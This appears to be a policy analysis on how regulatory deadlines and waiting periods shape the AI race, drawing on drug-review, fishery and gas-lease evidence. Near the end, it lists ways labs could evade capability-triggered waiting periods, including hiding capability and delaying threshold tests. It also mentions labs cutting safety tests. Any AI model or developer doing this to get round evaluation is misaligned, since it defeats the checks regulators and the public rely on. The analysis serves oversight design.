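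A limit on speed affects labs differently than a fixed cost does. If labs must wait before using a new model to help build its successor, the lab whose models are best at research loses the most. Its followers lose less, and some may catch up. A lab that slows down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they did, helps its competitors even more directly. These choices would have been strange if the two companies had only wanted to protect their position.

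Joint pacing is easier to suspect of self-interest, because it could preserve the labs' current ranking and spare them the expense of a faster race. Amodei presents protecting commercial advantage as one of its attractions. Preserving the ranking would also make the agreement easier to keep, since no lab would fall behind by complying. Competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements among rivals, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

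OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without penalizing those that take more precautions. In the same statement, it says that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that OpenAI had already called in September for international standards to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but no one wants to do so alone.

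Amodei replies to the critics that voluntary restraint cannot protect the public if even one lab ignores it. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. An established company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public in October, and Tech Trenches reports that it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead said two days later that the company would update that language.

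## Do dates set by rules slow the race or bring it forward?

Any law that restrains AI developers needs a starting date or some other trigger, and developers can change their plans before it applies. AI laws are too new for much evidence of this, but drug reviewers, fishing crews and gas companies have worked to dates set by rules for decades, and researchers have measured how they responded. All three groups changed the timing of their work because of the dates. How much harm this did depended on what they gave up to be on time, and in one case the rush did some good.

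### Drug reviews that had to finish on time

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA promised to review nine in ten applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, meaning those that treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy or that improve significantly on existing therapies. The limit for other drugs was 12 months, which was cut to ten in 1997. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

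No law forces the FDA to meet its drug review deadlines, but missing too many puts tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. Once a review is late, it can't count toward the target, so reviewers have much less reason to hurry.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. Approvals of other drugs peaked in month 12 when that was the deadline, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Because the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

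It is less certain that the rush made drugs more dangerous. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, said the FDA's own records lacked many too, and published new figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures showed severe problems in 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

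Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so the result could depend on a dispute over a few warnings.

The 2012 study covered more years and accounted for the disease each drug treated. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the critics had a stake in the result but also knew the records well. It is well established that approvals bunch before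 deadlines, and plausible but disputed that this causes harm.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that any harm from the deadlines happened at the end of the review, when the FDA settles a drug's warning label and its plan for managing risks. A reviewer short of time might finish the main assessment but rush the label and the plan. AI companies under pressure seem to treat safety reports similarly, publishing them weeks after the model.

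### Deadlines that nobody set

Drug reviewers also hurry to meet dates that carry no penalty. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15 percent of US approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. December's share was 21 percent in their sample from Europe and Asia, about three times the average. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.

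Cohen and colleagues think the FDA approves more drugs in December because reviewers want to finish pending work before a break. A quota is an unlikely explanation, since the agency's reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The difference was larger in years when a bigger share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if overwork made the reviews worse.

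Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that companies timed their riskiest applications to reach busy reviewers in December. Drugs whose formal deadline fell in December, whenever the FDA actually approved them, had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than the rest. The main remaining weakness is that people report more problems with popular drugs, although the result held after the study accounted for a drug's US market size.

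Even if the rush made drugs less safe, patients may have benefited from getting them sooner, and the study could not measure that benefit. Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies that would keep reviews moving. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could put drugs approved just before a holiday into a "holding tank" and look at them again in January.

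This evidence applies more to the people who review AI models than to the labs that build them. The voluntary government review in President Trump's June order lasts at most 30 days, so it limits the reviewer's time as the FDA's deadlines do. Reviewers who receive three models in the same month will have less time for each, and a second review once the rush is over might catch what they missed.

### Eight days to catch a year's fish

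For much of the 1990s, boats on the US West Coast competed for sablefish in a very short main season under a catch limit for the whole fleet. A crew that stayed in port during a storm lost fish to the crews that went out. In 2001 regulators gave each permit holder a fixed share of the catch, to take at any time in a seven-month season, so crews could wait for better weather without losing fish to others.

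Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, measured how often boats set out in bad weather before and after the change. Fishing on the windiest days fell by 79 percent (University of Washington, *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*, 2016), and the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent (NOAA Fisheries, *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*). The incident rate measures danger more directly, but better equipment or training could also have lowered it.

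In *A Safer Catch?*, Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the study to eight US fisheries. They compared most of these with a similar fishery that kept its old rules, which helps rule out general trends as the cause. Crews generally took fewer risks once they had individual quotas, and behavior changed most where the season had lengthened most.

| Fishery | Days open before quotas | Days open after | Boats before | Boats after |
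|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol Bay king crab | 4.5 | 93 | 243 | 70 |
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | 152 | 91 |
| Bering Sea snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | 188 | 72 |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 | 365 | 240 | 232 |
| Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | 34 | 23 |

For two years before individual quotas began in the Atlantic scallop fishery, regulators replaced one long season with quarterly catch limits and closed the fishery whenever boats reached the limit. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated that the revenue a crew had to expect before it would set out in high wind fell from about $2,300 under the old rules to $1,500 under the quarterly limits, then rose to $6,000 under individual quotas. Crews were apparently most willing to face bad weather when the fishery might close within weeks. But relative to a comparison fleet, the number of windy trips fell under both systems, by about 18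 percent under the quarterly limits and 24 percent under individual quotas.

For AI, this suggests that an industry-wide limit could make racing worse. Suppose a law capped the total computing power that all labs could use for large training runs each year. If any lab could draw on that total until it ran out, each would want to start its biggest run in January, before the others used it up. Giving each lab a fixed share would let it finish its safety work first and still have its full allowance in June.

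A drawback of fixed shares is that someone has to decide who gets them. The number of boats fell in all five fisheries in the table, by more than two thirds for king crab. A similar scheme for AI could strengthen the charge that safety rules protect established companies. Fishing also differs from AI because a crew that goes out in a storm mainly endangers itself, so it has strong reasons to stop once it would lose little by waiting.

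### Gas leases and the value of a rush

A company that leases land for gas drilling in the United States usually has three to ten years to drill a productive well. If it drills one in time, it keeps the lease for as long as the gas flows; otherwise it loses the lease.

In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024) studied 1,226 drilling areas in Louisiana's Haynesville Shale, most of them about a square mile. Drilling rose sharply in the months before the first lease in an area expired. Many leases let the company pay for a two-year extension, and in those areas the first peak was smaller and a larger one followed two years later. The extension therefore postponed much of the rush.

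Companies had drilled in 712 of the areas, and 74 percent of those had only one well. There was usually room for several, so many companies seem to have drilled the first well mainly to keep the land. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some of these wells were expected to lose money. Companies had changed when they drilled, but the wells drilled just before expiry were not noticeably worse than the others.

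The rush had a benefit, because it offset a delay caused by royalties. The landowner typically receives 20 to 25 percent of the revenue and pays none of the drilling costs, which makes drilling less profitable for the company and leads it to wait too long. Herrnstadt and colleagues measured total surplus, roughly the value of the gas minus the cost of producing it, whoever receives the money. A 25 percent royalty reduces this surplus, and adding a deadline recovers 7.3 percent of the loss, or 42.6 percent for conventional wells, where one well is enough for the whole lease. Without a royalty, a deadline only reduces the surplus, because the company would already have drilled at the best time.

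Whether a deadline helps therefore depends on whether people would otherwise move too slowly or too fast. Labs racing for a prize already release models too fast, and a date that hurries them makes this worse. Shared safety research moves too slowly because each lab would like the others to pay for it, so a legal date for delivering a method or a standard could help. But a lab might respond as the gas companies did and deliver just enough to keep its rights.

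### How an announcement can speed up what a law restricts

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn warned that climate policies could increase carbon emissions in the short run. If governments announce tighter future limits on fossil fuels, the owners of coal and oil expect lower profits later, so they sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, and people burn more. Sinn named this the green paradox. Economists use the broader term "announcement effect" when people respond to a rule before it applies.

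In a simple example, the owners of 100 tons of coal will sell all of it over two years. Mining is free, money next year is worth as much as money now, and the price each year is $100 minus $1 for every ton sold that year. Without a tax, the owners sell 50 tons a year at $50 a ton. If the government announces a tax of $20 a ton starting in the second year, they will move sales to the first year until they earn the same amount per ton in both. They then sell 60 tons in the first year at $40 and 40 tons in the second at $60, of which they keep $40. The tax raises first-year sales by a fifth without reducing the total.

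The result depends on whether the owners can sell earlier and whether they would sell the whole stock with or without the tax. If the tax made some coal unprofitable to mine, the total sold would also fall. If the tax took effect at once and applied equally in both years, the owners would have no reason to change when they sell.

Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested the theory in 2014 on the US Acid Rain Program. Congress passed the law in 1990, and its limits on sulfur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, reached the first power plants in 1995. In those years, owners of high-sulfur coal had the most reason to sell early. The researchers found strong evidence that coal prices fell after the announcement and some sign that plants burned more coal. They found no evidence that plants burned more high-sulfur coal, which would have done the most damage. They think market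 conditions and other regulations prevented the paradox, although the owners had the incentive Sinn described.

An announcement effect may have occurred in the scallop fishery. Fishing increased significantly in the years before individual quotas were introduced, as new boats entered. Their owners may have hoped that a record of catches would earn them a quota, but the rules excluded most of them. If a regulator bases an exemption on what people did before anyone expected the rule, they gain nothing by rushing.

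An AI lab can bring forward less of its work than a coal owner can. If it is already training models as fast as its chips allow, it can't do much more research before a law takes effect. It can release a nearly finished model early, most easily by shortening the final tests. A future restriction could also discourage slow investments such as data centers, just as the fear of nationalization discourages an oil company from investing.

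### AI laws that start on a date

The European Union's AI Act contains an exemption that could encourage developers to rush releases. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A lab that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore has two more years to comply than one that released a model a day later.

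OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff. METR received the model four weeks before its release, so OpenAI could probably have launched a week sooner by cutting the evaluation short. It didn't, which is some evidence that the exemption mattered little to OpenAI or that the company expected to have to follow the rules anyway. This one release doesn't show how other developers reacted.

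An exemption for existing models can also work like a gas lease. If a regulator counted later versions as the same model, a lab could release an early version before the date and keep improving it under the old rules. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to define how much a model can change before it counts as new.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers less reason to hurry. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These duties apply to the company, so launching a model in December doesn't avoid them. California's law also already requires developers to publish frameworks. In the case of coal, similar existing rules may have helped prevent a rush to burn high-sulfur fuel. The New York date does create a small incentive to run risky tests early. A lab might prefer December to January because an accident in December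 would fall under California's 15-day reporting limit rather than New York's 72-hour one.

Anthropic's delayed pretraining run, by contrast, will now start after the New York date. A company that feared the new duties would have had reason to start sooner, though the law may still have affected Anthropic's other decisions.

Labs launch models so often that a launch shortly before a legal date is not, by itself, evidence of a rush. At the pace of autumn 2026, when labs launched at least ten models in 11 weeks, about four launches would fall in the 30 days before any date. If launches came at random, it would take eight in those 30 days to make chance an unlikely explanation. An internal message showing that a company had moved a launch to avoid a rule would be much stronger evidence.

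### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no compliance date for developers to beat. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast labs develop AI.

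In Gan's model, an agreement of this kind doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. It can reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but labs respond by going faster. Suppose the agreement led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing labs would then put the remaining 75 percent into capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

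Audits might instead make each month of safety research more productive. If they raised productivity by a quarter and labs kept to their old pace, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs speed up when safety research is more productive, so it would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The model doesn't cover how well the audits work, and an audit that caught a dangerous AI system before release could have a larger benefit than these figures.

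The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Labs have little reason to rush ahead of such a law, since it would not limit their speed. A law that did limit speed could give them a reason to rush if they saw it coming. Suppose all labs must halve their pace from a known date, when one lab is three months ahead of a rival. The rival would then need six months to make up the same ground. If a head start is rewarded as Gan assumes, the leader's odds against that rival rise from about 1.25:1 to about 1.6:1. Each lab would therefore want to be as far ahead as possible when the limit begins, and the months before it could be the fastest of the race.

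### A waiting period that starts with the model

A rule can avoid much of this problem if the period it sets begins when a lab reaches a certain capability. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that labs be legally required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days.

Suppose a lab wants to use such a model for research and will finish testing it on 15 July. The lab could finish on 30 June by skipping the last 15 days of tests.

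| Rule | First research use with full tests | First research use with shortened tests | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 15 July | 30 June | 15 days |
| 90-day wait, only for models finished from 1 July | 13 October | 30 June | 105 days |
| 90-day wait for every much stronger model | 13 October | 28 September | 15 days |

If a rule imposes a waiting period but exempts models finished before a set date, each day of testing a lab skips gains it a week. If the wait applies to all covered models regardless of when they were finished, a skipped day gains only one day, as it would without any rule. Applying the wait to all of them removes the extra reward for beating the date, but labs would still race to reach the capability first because they would still benefit from being early.

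If a compulsory waiting period began when a model finished training, a lab could run its tests during the wait, and skipping them would not let it release the model any sooner. This may be the most useful feature of a waiting period, because labs under pressure cut tests to avoid delaying release.

A law that introduces a waiting period has to take effect on some date, and a lab close to the threshold would want to cross it before then. Lawmakers could apply the wait to all models above the threshold, including those finished before the law took effect. A lab that rushed would then gain at most the time until that date.

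Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the effect of one wait, in which all three labs in the racing scenario stop capability research for three months and then return to their old research share. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent if they stop at the beginning, and to about 71 percent if they stop halfway to the final capability level. The early stop delays the finish by only about five weeks, because the labs' computing power keeps growing while they wait and they work faster afterward. The halfway stop delays it by about two and a half months, but the labs spend the wait with more dangerous systems in use. Amodei's rule is milder than either stop, since a lab could continue its research with older models. A single wait therefore makes a small difference, and a law would have to impose several to change the outcome much.

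Waiting periods also create incentives that a fixed date does not:

- **Staying below the threshold.** If only a "much stronger" model triggers the wait, a lab can improve its models in small steps. If the trigger were a 20 percent gain on some test, two gains of 10 percent would give slightly more progress without any wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would close this gap.
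- **Hiding capability.** A lab could put off the test that shows it has crossed the threshold, or make less effort to bring out the model's full ability. Outside evaluators with access to models during training would make this harder.
- **Starting the clock early.** A lab might declare an unfinished version ready, let the wait run, and then use a stronger version. This is the equivalent of drilling one well to hold the land.
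- **Moving the work.** A lab in a country without the rule doesn't wait. If a lab triggered two waits a year, it would lose four to six months a year to a foreign rival that could use its new models at once.

The first three depend on what regulators can measure. A calendar date is easy to verify, while a capability threshold requires a test that labs can't easily manipulate. Refundable deposits could add a penalty for cheating, but someone would still have to detect the cheating.

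Among labs that follow the rule, a waiting period should not change who is ahead. A leader that reaches the threshold three months before its rival also finishes waiting three months earlier. The rival catches up while the leader waits, then falls behind again during its own wait. This makes the rule easier for a leader to accept than a voluntary pause, in which only the leader loses time.

A 90-day minimum wait for the lab would also be a deadline for evaluators to object if the lab could proceed automatically on day 91. Their decisions would then bunch at the end of the period, as those of the FDA's drug reviewers do. The law could reduce the time pressure by letting evaluators extend the wait when they find a serious problem, or by making the lab wait for their approval, however long it takes. Either change would make labs less certain about when they could continue and give evaluators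 more power to delay a model for poor reasons.
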